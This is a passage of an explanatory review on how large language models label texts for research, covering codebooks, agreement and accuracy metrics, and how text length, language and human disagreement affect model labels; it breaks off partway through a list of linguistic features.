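# How texts and category definitions affect labels assigned by large language models

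## How a language model labels text and how its labels are scored

Annotation, or labelling, means assigning each text in a collection to one or more predefined categories. A political scientist might sort news reports into protests, riots and assassinations, and a social-media company might mark comments as hateful or not. People can then count the labels, use them in a regression or train another program on them. For a long time, research assistants, experts and crowd workers, whom researchers hire by the task on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, did this work. Since 2023, large language models (LLMs) have done much of it. These are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take a written instruction and produce a written answer. The quality of their answers depends partly on the model, but also on the texts, which may be short, garbled or ambiguous, and on the categories,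 which may be well or badly defined.

### From codebook to label

Annotators follow written instructions called a codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, divide the entry for each category into a name, a definition of about one sentence, clarifications about what else belongs and what does not, and sometimes examples. One of their codebooks covers political violence in Pakistan. It defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single informal crowd that turns violent, and adds that neither group may be a state force. Students fighting the police are therefore labeled "violent political demonstration", although many newspapers would call that a riot. This codebook has 12 categories and about 1,600 words. Another, for sentences in party manifestos, has 142 categories and about 3,900 words.

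To label a text with a model, a researcher writes a prompt (the text that the model receives) containing the codebook, the text to be labeled, and a request for a category name. The model generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The label is the first part of the reply that matches a category name in the codebook, since the reply has no separate place for it. In one trial, Halterman and Keith gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, a news story about schoolboys whose demonstration ended in scuffles and gunfire when they met Rangers at a barricade. The model returned "violent political demonstration" and then, against instructions, a paragraph of explanation. A short script matched the opening words to the codebook and ignored the rest.

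Errors can arise when a label is read from a model's output. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) asked models to modernise the spelling of sixteenth- and seventeenth-century English. Most models got more than 97% of words right, but one scored 32%, largely because it returned remarks like "no_change" instead of the word itself.

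The script then starts over with the next text, so the model usually has no memory of the previous one. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, points out that human annotators, who do remember earlier texts, tend to drift in their understanding of a category during a project. A model avoids that kind of drift unless the researcher puts several texts into one prompt to save money.

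Researchers call the procedure zero-shot when the model gets no labelled texts to learn the task from, and few-shot when the prompt includes a few texts with their correct labels. The distinction is not always clear, since a codebook may contain its own examples, as the Pakistani one does. Neither version changes the model. A supervised classifier, an older kind of program, has to learn each new task from hundreds or thousands of hand-labelled texts.

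### Why researchers turned to models

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) started the rush to label text with language models. The researchers gave ChatGPT the codebooks they had written for their research assistants and had it label 6,183 tweets and news articles, for instance as relevant or irrelevant to online content moderation. Taking the assistants' labels as correct, they found that ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than crowd workers' on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

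The comparison somewhat favored the model. Gilardi and colleagues scored only texts on which both assistants had agreed, which removed many of the hard ones. The crowd workers were also a weak standard of comparison, since two of them gave the same text the same label only 56% of the time. ChatGPT correctly labeled between 59% and 83% of texts as relevant or irrelevant, depending on the collection. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, so these figures don't describe current models.

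Later results are mixed. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, had GPT-4 guess a politician's party from a single tweet. It was right 93% of the time for the United States, more often than experts and crowd workers, and in all 11 countries it beat classifiers trained on 5,000 messages per party. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that models performed poorly even on synchronous singing, which human annotators identified with near-perfect agreement.

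Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, reviews this record and introduces ContentBench, a test of 1,000 short posts about academic papers in five categories: genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, questions and statements of procedure. The best of 59 low-cost models agreed with the reference labels on 97–99% of posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed on only 79.6% of posts in the half of the test that balances the five categories, so some of the early pessimism was about a model that researchers no longer need to use. Many of the other models still had trouble with sarcasm. On the balanced half, the 59 models on average correctly labeled 52% of the sarcastic posts and at least 93% of the posts in every other category.

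I would not carry the 97–99% over to ordinary data, however.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and both models supplied the reference labels along with Claude Opus 4.1. Haman kept a post only when all three models agreed on its label, then checked the labels by hand. This selection leaves clear cases, but real collections also contain many unclear ones.

### Scoring labels against a reference

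Researchers score a model's labels against reference labels. These usually come from people, though Törnberg could use the politicians' actual parties and Haman used a jury of models. When careful readers disagree about a text's label, it is a serious question whether human labels should be the standard. Even when they agree, as Tichý and colleagues note, a good score means that the model conformed to a working definition, which may be a poor one.

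Suppose a researcher wants to find the political posts in a collection of 1,000, and the reference labels mark 100 as political. The base rate, the share of texts that truly belong to the category, is 10%. The model finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 60 others.

| | Model: political | Model: not political | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: political | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reference: not political | 60 | 840 | 900 |
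| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of texts whose model label matches the reference label, which here is (80 + 840) / 1,000, or 92%. A program that marked every post "not political" without reading any would get 900 posts right and score 90%, but it would find no political posts. Most of the model's 92% comes from the 840 posts it correctly labeled "not political", and there are always many such posts when a category is rare. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) rejects accuracy as a measure for search engines for the same reason, since normally more than 99.9% of documents are irrelevant to a query.

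Precision and recall leave out the 840 texts that were correctly left unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are right, here 80 of 140, or 57%. Recall is the share of true cases found, 80 of 100, or 80%. Raising one tends to lower the other. A model that flags every text in this collection has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%. Which measure matters more depends on the use. A lawyer searching for every relevant document needs high recall and accepts false alarms, whereas someone quoting a few typical political posts needs high precision.

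F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The model's F1 is 0.67. Researchers use the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model that flagged everything would have an ordinary average of 55% but an F1 of only 0.18. With several categories, researchers often report macro F1, the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

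Cohen's kappa takes a different route and asks how much of the agreement chance would have produced anyway. The model flags 14% of posts and the reference labels mark 10%. If the model had scattered its flags at random, both would say "political" for 0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4% of posts and "not political" for 0.86 × 0.90 = 77.4%, which makes 78.8% agreement for no skill at all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

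κ = (0.92 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) = 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The program that never flags anything scores 0.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines Krippendorff's alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and estimates the expected disagreement from all annotators' labels pooled together. In the example, the observed disagreement is 8% and the expected disagreement is 21.1%, so alpha is also 0.62. Alpha can handle any number of annotators, missing labels and graded scales. In Krippendorff's own small example, two people agree on six items out of ten, and their alpha is 0.095.

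Gaps between raw agreement and alpha also occur in real data. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), human annotators gave matching labels 79.2% of the time, but the average alpha was only 0.585. Several categories had high raw agreement and a low alpha because one answer dominated.

Conventions differ on whether 0.62 is good agreement. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a widely used 1977 scale by Landis and Koch on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Evaluation in information retrieval* treats agreement below 0.67 as a dubious basis for an evaluation, though it notes that the cut-off depends on the purpose. The researcher with the 1,000 posts could cite either, but would do better to report the table.

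### Consistency

Consistency is how far labels stay the same across repeated runs, reworded prompts or different models. It is easy to measure because it needs no reference labels, but consistent labels can still be wrong. Suppose the model in the example flags every post containing the word "election", including those about football clubs and school prefects. If it does this in ten runs, it makes the same 60 false flags each time, so its consistency across runs is perfect even though its precision is only 57%.

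Tichý and colleagues found a mild case of this when they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. At low temperatures, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned identical labels on every run (a kappa of 1), even though those labels were of lower quality. But if a text has one correct label and the model gives it two different ones, at least one of them is wrong.

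Agreement between runs also depends on what varies between them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) distinguishes variation across repeated samples from one model and prompt, across different prompts to one model, and across different models. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 versions of the task. All versions used the same definitions, but they differed in whether the prompt asked about the two categories together or separately, presented tweets singly or in sixes, and requested a confidence score. Repeated runs of one version agreed with a median kappa of 0.91 (in a variant for more than two sets of labels). The median was 0.76 between versions and 0.54 against the majority label of human annotators.

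The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version. Three runs of any single combination would have given similar figures, so a researcher who tried only that combination would not have seen this variation.

### What a single score describes

The base rate alone can transform a score. Let the model from the example keep its habits exactly, finding 80% of political posts and wrongly flagging one in fifteen of the rest, and give it collections with fewer or more political posts:

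| Political posts per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 66 | 93% | 11% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 | 92% | 57% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 320 | 40 | 88% | 89% | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is highest in the collection where eight out of nine flags are wrong. These figures assume that the model's error rate within each category stays the same across collections, which is optimistic because a new collection may also contain longer posts, another language or more irony.

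Changing the categories also changes the scores. Tichý and colleagues tested 48 models on nine linguistic tasks. Nearly all the models tested on identifying four Middle English nouns in their many spellings scored above 95% accuracy, and most scored above 99%. On sorting uses of the word "like" in conversation, the best model reached about 95%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the most expensive models in the test, scored lower on that task than the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash. Consistency also varies by category. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five models repeatedly labelled song lyrics, and their labels were most stable for self-esteem and generally less stable for seeking recognition.

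An average score therefore applies only to the collection of texts and the set of categories used to calculate it. What happens to the labels when either changes?

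## Length, readability and other measurable properties of a text

A researcher can compute some properties of a text before anyone labels it, such as its length, vocabulary variety, sentence length and language. If one of these reliably predicted a model's errors, the researcher could send the texts most at risk to people and leave the rest to the model. There is little evidence that any of them does. Length predicts errors in one large study but not in another, and readability scores hardly predict them at all. Language can matter a great deal, but how much depends on the language and the model.

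### Seven models and 567 descriptions of rituals

*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, January 2026) reports the most thorough test. It used 567 passages about rituals in 73 cultures from the electronic Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' writing. The passages range from 43 to 8,924 words, with a median of 653, which is much longer than the tweets and headlines on which LLMs had done well in earlier studies.

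The models had to label each passage for 121 features of the ritual. The main set has 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether the ritual involves dancing, and 15 with several options, such as a level of emotional arousal from 0 to 5. A single expert supplied nearly all the reference labels. The other six features concern synchrony, such as whether people sing or march in unison. Two people independently labelled each passage for these six.

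Six of the seven models received the passage along with each feature's name, a short definition and the possible answers. The seventh, Perplexity Sonar, searches the web. It got only the name of the ritual, the culture and the details of the source, so its scores show what it could find online and not how well it handles a passage. Goodall and colleagues tried asking about one feature at a time and about a whole group of related features at once. With the open models they also ran the grouped version ten times and took the commonest answer. These are the best results for each model on the main set:

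| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Each number is an average over features, so F1 is not the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The better models found most of the features that were present but also reported many that were absent. On the six synchrony features, the best F1 was 0.54.

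These scores are poor, though far above the average F1 of 0.02 for a program that always gives the most common answer. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and even the best of them are well behind those of late 2026. The prompts were also fairly basic. Goodall and colleagues did not write a detailed codebook with examples for each feature, and they note that one might have helped.

### What length does to the errors

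The researchers used mixed-effects models, a kind of regression for data with repeated measurements of the same items, to find out which passages were hard to label. Each passage went through several language models and prompts, and a confusing passage would lower all its scores together. The regression therefore gives each passage its own starting level, then estimates how much length, readability and the other predictors raise or lower the result. One set of regressions predicts a passage's F1. Another, fitted to more than 1.1 million individual labels, predicts whether each label is right, separately for features that were present in the passage and features that were absent.

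The second set produces odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a model correctly rejects an absent feature 80% of the time, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. An odds ratio is the number those odds are multiplied by when a predictor goes up by one unit, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. For length, the unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical distance from the average. Goodall and colleagues took the logarithm of length first, so going from 300 to 600 words counts as much as going from 3,000 to 6,000.

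An increase of one standard deviation in passage length cut the odds that a model correctly rejected an absent feature by 42% (odds ratio 0.58). A model that correctly rejected 80% of absent features would reject about 70% in the longer passage. The same increase raised the odds of detecting a present feature by 8% (odds ratio 1.08), so a model that detected 70% of present features would detect between 71% and 72%.

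The first effect matters more because most features are absent from most rituals. Suppose a passage has 18 present features and 97 absent ones, about the proportion in the data. At the rates above, the model flags about 13 features correctly and about 19 wrongly. In a passage one standard deviation longer, it still flags about 13 correctly but flags 29 wrongly.

Goodall and colleagues suggest that longer passages contain more wording that superficially matches a feature. A long account of a funeral might mention a dance at last year's harvest, and the model might then label the funeral as including dancing.

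Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been right, however. On average, human coders missed 51% of the synchrony features that were present, while wrongly reporting only 4% of those that were absent. If the expert who labelled the main set also overlooked features, and did so more often in long passages, some of the models' correct flags would have been counted as errors. Some support for this comes from the same archive. Syme, Motos and Placek (2026), in *Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models*, had GPT-4 label texts about ritual fasting in 56 societies and found systematic omissions in the human annotations. GPT-4 matched or beat the human coders on well-defined variables, even though it is older than any of the seven models in the larger study. LLMs can evidently label ethnographic prose well when the questions are few and clear.

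Length also had little effect on the overall score. An increase of one standard deviation in length lowered a passage's F1 by 0.015, whereas using Llama 3.2 instead of GPT-OSS lowered it by about 0.24. Longer passages probably describe more features. A higher base rate tends to raise F1 even when the model makes more mistakes, so a researcher who looked only at F1 could easily miss the extra false flags.

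### Readability, region and what remains unexplained

Readability formulas use features such as word and sentence length to estimate how hard a text is to read. One of them, the Gunning Fog index, gives the years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text on first reading. The ritual passages scored from 6.4 to 19.9, or from primary school to postgraduate level, but the scores did not predict F1. Lexical diversity, which measures how far a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive, did not predict F1 either. The year of publication also had no effect, which is a little surprising given the archaic vocabulary of some older ethnographies.

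Region had a modest effect. Passages from Oceania scored 0.043 lower in F1 than those from the comparison region. North American passages scored 0.030 lower, a difference that could be due to chance, although North America also tended to rank near the bottom in separate tests of individual models. There were only 66 passages from Oceania and 47 from North America. The cause of the lower scores is unknown, but it could be the style of the writing, the complexity of the rituals or a shortage of similar material in the models' training data. Perplexity Sonar did best on European rituals, probably because there is more about them online.

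Together, these text properties explained very little of the variation in F1. The choice of model and prompt accounted for 36.5% of it, and adding length, readability, lexical diversity, region and year raised this only to 38.6%. (The paper's supplement gives 33.2% and 36.0%.) When the regression also included a separate baseline for each passage, the share rose to 71.6%. This suggests that some passages were consistently harder than others, but mostly for reasons that the measured properties do not capture.

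One possible reason is that difficulty depends on the category as well as the passage. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared models with human coders on 14 political science tasks and traced much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the coding rules as well as in the texts. An account of a funeral, for example, may make it obvious that people danced but leave it unclear how distressed they were.

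### Other predictors of error

The feature predicted errors better than the passage did. In the regressions on individual labels, about 87% of the variation not explained by the predictors was between features and 13% was between passages. Properties of the feature were also much more predictive of whether a model would detect a feature that was present. Adding them raised the explained variation from 3.8% to 22.5%.

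Most of that came from the difference between yes-or-no features and features with several options. When a feature was present, the odds of a correct detection were 90% lower if it had several options. At that ratio, a model that correctly detected 70% of yes-or-no features would correctly detect about 19% of features with several options. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 0.03 to 0.35, because only 15 features had several options. When a feature was absent, the odds of a correct label were about four times higher if it had several options, probably because the models could be right just by choosing zero. Features with longer descriptions tended to have slightly lower F1 scores, and models recognized that a feature was absent more reliably when the feature was rare.

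The models also tended to do better on features that people agreed about more. Across the synchrony features, the correlation between the two human coders' kappa and the models' F1 was 0.61. The models' average F1 was 0.57 for singing in unison, where kappa was 0.92, and 0.31 for marching and other movement in unison, where kappa was below 0.40. But there were only six features, and praying didn't fit the pattern well, since people agreed about it more than about chanting but the models did worse on it.

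The models misread the hard cases in different ways. Their average kappa with one another was 0.23, compared with 0.57 for the human coders. Llama 3.2 lowered the average by reporting nearly every feature as present when asked about one feature at a time. But even GPT-OSS and GPT-5 Nano, the pair that agreed most, reached only 0.60.

Labels also tended to be more accurate when a model gave the same answer across repeated runs. For the four open models, Goodall and colleagues counted how many of the ten runs gave the most common answer. The label was right 81% of the time when more than nine-tenths of the runs agreed and 68% of the time when half or fewer agreed, but accuracy was lowest, at about 65%, when between 51% and 70% agreed. Even the 81% is below the score of about 84% that always answering "absent" would get on the main set.

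Self-agreement was a better indicator of correctness for the stronger models. Its correlation with correctness was 0.36 for GPT-OSS and 0.23 for DeepSeek, but close to zero for the two small models. Qwen 3 gave its most common answer in 99.5% of runs on average but was right only 67% of the time, so repeated runs of a model like that cost money and reveal almost nothing.

### Shorter texts and different tasks

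*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) found almost no relationship between the length of a conflict report and models' errors in classifying it. Four models sorted 1,000 notes from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into six categories, such as battles, riots and violence against civilians. The notes came from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project, which records political violence around the world. The rank correlation between length and errors, on a scale from −1 to 1, was between −0.055 and 0.012 for every model in both countries.

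Muki and Owolabi also divided the notes by length into short, medium, long and very long. Error rates in the first three groups stayed within three percentage points of each model's average. The very long notes had the lowest error rates for all four models, which, if anything, suggests the opposite of the "performance loss from verbosity" that Muki and Owolabi describe. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only 17 such notes from Nigeria and two from Cameroon.

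Several things could explain the difference from the ritual study:

- **The range of lengths.** A conflict note is a short description of one event, and few in the sample were very long. The ritual passages ran from a paragraph to a long chapter, so length had far more room to matter.
- **The task.** A conflict note gets exactly one of six labels. A ritual passage gets 115 separate answers, nearly all of which should be "absent", and each extra page is another chance to answer "present" by mistake. The harm from length in the ritual study came almost entirely from mistakes of this kind.
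- **The models.** Muki and Owolabi tested Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, all small open models and much weaker than the best current ones. This is probably the least important difference, since the ritual study also included small models, one of them Llama 3.2 3B.

Of these, the task seems the likeliest cause to me, but neither study varied one factor while holding the others fixed.

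The country affected accuracy more than the length did. All four models were 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate on Cameroon than on Nigeria. The two sets of notes may differ in their mix of events as well as in their wording. Training on similar texts nearly closed the gap. Another version of Llama, which Muki and Owolabi trained on about 81,000 African conflict events, was 97.0% accurate for Nigeria and 96.4% for Cameroon.

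A third study helps explain why readability scores are such poor predictors. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025) asked experts to invent a short label for each of 15 quotations from interviews and reviews, instead of choosing from a list, and to rate how difficult this was from 1 to 3. Difficulty rose with length but had no clear relation to readability. The rank correlation with difficulty, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.9 for length and 0.05 for Flesch Reading Ease, a score based on words per sentence and syllables per word.

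Individual quotations show how Flesch scores can differ from difficulty ratings. One reviewer wrote that the food was delicious and the waiter "incredibly helpful and attentive". The long words give this quotation a Flesch score of 42, which counts as difficult, but it got the lowest possible difficulty rating. A rambling remark about how people "eat up guilt" and ruin themselves scored 89, which counts as easy, because its words and sentences are short. The experts rated it 2.25 because its main point is hard to identify.

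The six models in this study were small and old, from TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters to Llama 3 with 8 billion. Experts generally rated the models' labels above human ones for easy quotations and below them for difficult ones. The study used only 15 quotations, so this is at most weak evidence that models err more on longer texts. The longest quotation, at 1,117 characters, is far shorter than the typical ritual passage.

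### Language, dialect and translation

The effect of language is hard to isolate because texts in different languages usually differ in content too. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having native speakers and long-term residents rewrite 400 items of standard Vietnamese in six regional varieties. The rewrites were almost exactly as long as the originals and were intended to keep their meaning. One of the four tasks was to label the emotion in a social-media post, and the other three tested reading and inference.

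Across ten models, the dialects lowered average scores by 2.8 percentage points. Northern rewrites, which are closest to the standard language, did not lower scores, while rewrites in a dialect from one part of central Vietnam lowered them by 6.2 points. On emotion labelling in that central dialect, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B fell from 51% to 34%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 60%. GPT-4o's average over the four tasks never fell by more than about two points on any dialect. Current models may lose less, because GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, dates from 2024 and the other nine were small open models.

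Tran and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a low probability to a text's wording. The two dialects with the highest perplexity had the largest losses, and the northern one, with perplexity slightly below that of standard Vietnamese, had none. Computing perplexity requires no labels. It may predict losses better than a readability score does because it depends on what a language model has learned from its training text, but six dialects are too few to establish this. Reviewers also judged that only 72% of the rewrites fully preserved the meaning, so changes in content may have caused some of the losses.

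If a model has seen little text in a language, one remedy is to translate everything into English first. Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026), in *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, tested this on Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. They had models sort sentences from online news comments by the beliefs about language they expressed, for instance that Luxembourgish is dying out or that foreigners must learn it to belong. The models labelled the same comments in the original and in German, French and English translations. The scores below are weighted F1, an average in which larger categories count for more:

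| Model | Luxembourgish | German | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.558 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.596 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.537 | 0.518 | 0.507 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.514 |
| Magistral Small | 0.436 | 0.450 | 0.461 | 0.462 |

Translating the Luxembourgish comments into English raised GPT-5's score by about four points and lowered DeepSeek's by about five. Correcting the translations by hand brought no consistent improvement. Milano and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep the original text, which seems right for this case because translation can remove the spelling and tone that reveal a commenter's attitude, and the possible gain is small. However, Luxembourgish is a favourable case for keeping the original because it is closely related to German. GPT-5 is also now more than a year old.

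Other languages cause bigger problems. *Universal NER v2* (2026) compared how Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Mini and human annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations in 19 multilingual datasets. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30–60% fewer names than the humans. Someone using these labels to compare how often Korean and Greek newspapers mention foreign companies could mistake a weakness of the model for a difference between the newspapers. In *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to find news about economic policy uncertainty did best in English and Spanish and worst in languages such as Tigrinya and Khmer.

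Newer models still do worse in languages other than English, at least on tests of comprehension, which is necessary for labelling but not the same as it. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores averaged 0.077 lower in the other languages than in English. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score, 0.489, but also the largest drop, 0.101.

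The gap is widest for languages with very little written material. On *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% in English and 32% on the same questions in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. A researcher could not predict a drop that large from accuracy on English texts, so a project that covers several languages needs some reference labels in each.

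## Texts on which human readers disagree

Some of the ritual passages were consistently harder than others, and length and readability did not explain why. Ambiguity may be one reason. A text is ambiguous under a codebook when careful readers who follow that codebook label it differently. Ambiguity therefore depends on both the text and the rule, so a new rule can remove it without any change to the text.

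A delegate of the Maldives told the United Nations that damage to the environment was "seriously threatening the very survival of our people". Nakamura and colleagues list this passage as ambiguous for their category, speeches that frame climate change as an international security threat. Their codebook included threats to existence "without security jurisdiction" as a borderline case but gave no label for it. The passage would clearly belong in a broader category that covered every mention of environmental harm, and clearly not in a narrower one that required a mention of war, terrorism or the Security Council.

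Long or badly written texts can still be unambiguous. In the English transcript of an Indian village assembly, one speaker complains that rain gets into the ration shop and has spoiled the food. The grammar is broken, but the speaker doesn't mention public money, so the category "fund allocation" clearly doesn't apply. A fluent sentence from a party manifesto was harder to label. Its claim that nobody needs a safety net "unless you've turned the health system into a highwire act" could be a moral appeal or an ordinary complaint about policy.

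A text can also have one correct label that some readers miss. In an example from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, two annotators judge the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge marks it true, and the other marks it false both times it comes up. The claim is true, so the annotator without medical knowledge is simply wrong. Chew and colleagues write the label that annotator i gives to text j on occasion t as

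Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label, β_j is the error that the text tends to cause, ρ_i is the annotator's habitual error, and σ_ijt is a momentary slip, for instance from tiredness. Researchers cannot separate these terms with only one label per text. Chew and colleagues also offer a version for subjective tasks, such as detecting hate speech, in which each annotator has their own true label.

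Unclear instructions are another source of disagreement. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) lists them alongside uncertain sentence meaning and annotators' behaviour. (Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.) *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a scheme that also includes missing information and sloppy work. Better instructions can help with some of these causes but will not prevent sloppy work.

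### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues wanted to know how much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguity. They chose one category and drew 100 random texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The texts include short campaign messages, diplomats' oral histories and medieval advice to princes. The three researchers labelled all 1,400 texts themselves, yes or no, without discussing hard cases. Ten models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. Some supplementary analyses add three Claude models.

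Agreement between pairs of human coders ranged from 98.7% for negative campaigning to 53.3% for emotive rhetoric in parliament. With three coders and two labels, the coders either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. The 53.3% therefore means that the coders were unanimous on only 30 of the 100 parliamentary speeches, compared with about 25 if they had chosen labels by tossing coins.

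Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks at 80% human agreement:

| | Nine tasks above 80% | Five tasks below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two humans | 89% | 67% |
| Agreement between a human and a model, without Mistral 7B | 89–91% | 69–76% |
| Agreement between a human and Mistral 7B | 78% | 57% |
| Models' agreement with one human when the other two agree | 91% | 74% |
| Models' agreement with one human when the other two split | 67% | 62% |
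| Disagreement among models (Gini) when humans are unanimous | 0.067 | 0.141 |
| Disagreement among models (Gini) when humans split | 0.238 | 0.254 |

All the models except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. They also disagreed with people most on the texts that people disagreed on. To show this, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one reader's labels, sorted the texts by whether the other two readers agreed, and compared the models' labels with those set aside.

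The published agreement rates imply that when two coders agreed, the third gave the same label about 94% of the time in the easier tasks and 74% in the harder ones. The models did so 91% and 74% of the time. When two coders split, the third had to agree with one of them and so was always in the majority. The 67% is therefore the rate at which the models gave the majority's label on texts where the coders disagreed. Random guessing between the two labels would give it half the time.

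### Disagreement among models

The last two rows of the table use Gini impurity. If p is the share of models that answer yes, then

Gini = 2p(1 − p)

Disagreement among the models' votes on a text is the chance that two votes, drawn at random with replacement, differ. It is 0 when all ten models agree. With two categories, a nine-to-one vote gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, an eight-to-two vote gives 0.32, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.5. With more than two categories, the formula is one minus the sum of the squared shares. In the easier tasks, the average was 0.067 on texts where the humans were unanimous and 0.238 on texts where they split.

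Disagreement among models can therefore be used to find contested texts without human labels, but it misses many of them. An average of 0.238 lies between a nine-to-one and an eight-to-two vote, so the models were often close to unanimous on texts that people disagreed about.

Even when all models agree on a label, it may be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this happens more with more accurate models. In an extreme case, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), an average of 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

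A researcher with only one model can check whether its label changes when the prompt is changed. Nakamura and colleagues wrote 64 versions of each prompt by including or omitting six components, and tested them on seven open models. For every model except Mistral 7B, the labels varied more on texts that the human coders disagreed about. Repeating an identical prompt was less informative. Over ten runs at a high temperature, GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that the coders disagreed about and 11% of the other texts. For Gemma 3 27B the figures were 2% and 1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

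### Specialists and crowd workers

The three coders were not specialists in most of the 14 subjects, so their disagreements might have come from a lack of knowledge. To check this, Nakamura and colleagues recruited political scientists with doctorates and relevant expertise, two for climate security and three for fiscal policy in World Bank loans. The specialists labelled 20 texts per task, half of them the texts on which the models agreed most and half those on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts with the most model agreement and 60% of the time on those with the least. Agreement among the three coders also fell by 33 percentage points. The sample was only 40 texts, but expertise evidently did not remove the disagreement.

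Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Nakamura and colleagues paid 165 Americans to label 20 texts each, chosen in the same way for all 14 tasks. The workers' disagreement, measured by average Gini impurity, was 0.24 on the texts that divided the models least and 0.38 on those that divided them most. The workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20 compared with 0.33, and the models did better in 11 of the 14 tasks. A worker's education, political knowledge and news reading did not predict agreement with the coders in a regression that controlled for differences between tasks.

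### Linguistic features of contested texts

If certain kinds of wording made texts ambiguous, a researcher could find the ambiguous ones by computer. Nakamura and colleagues tested six features that earlier research had linked to difficulty or ambiguity:

- the length of the text
- the rarity of its words
- hedges and conditionals, such as "might" and "unless"
- pronouns that could refer to more than one thing
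- negations
- flaws such as misspellings and broken-off sentences

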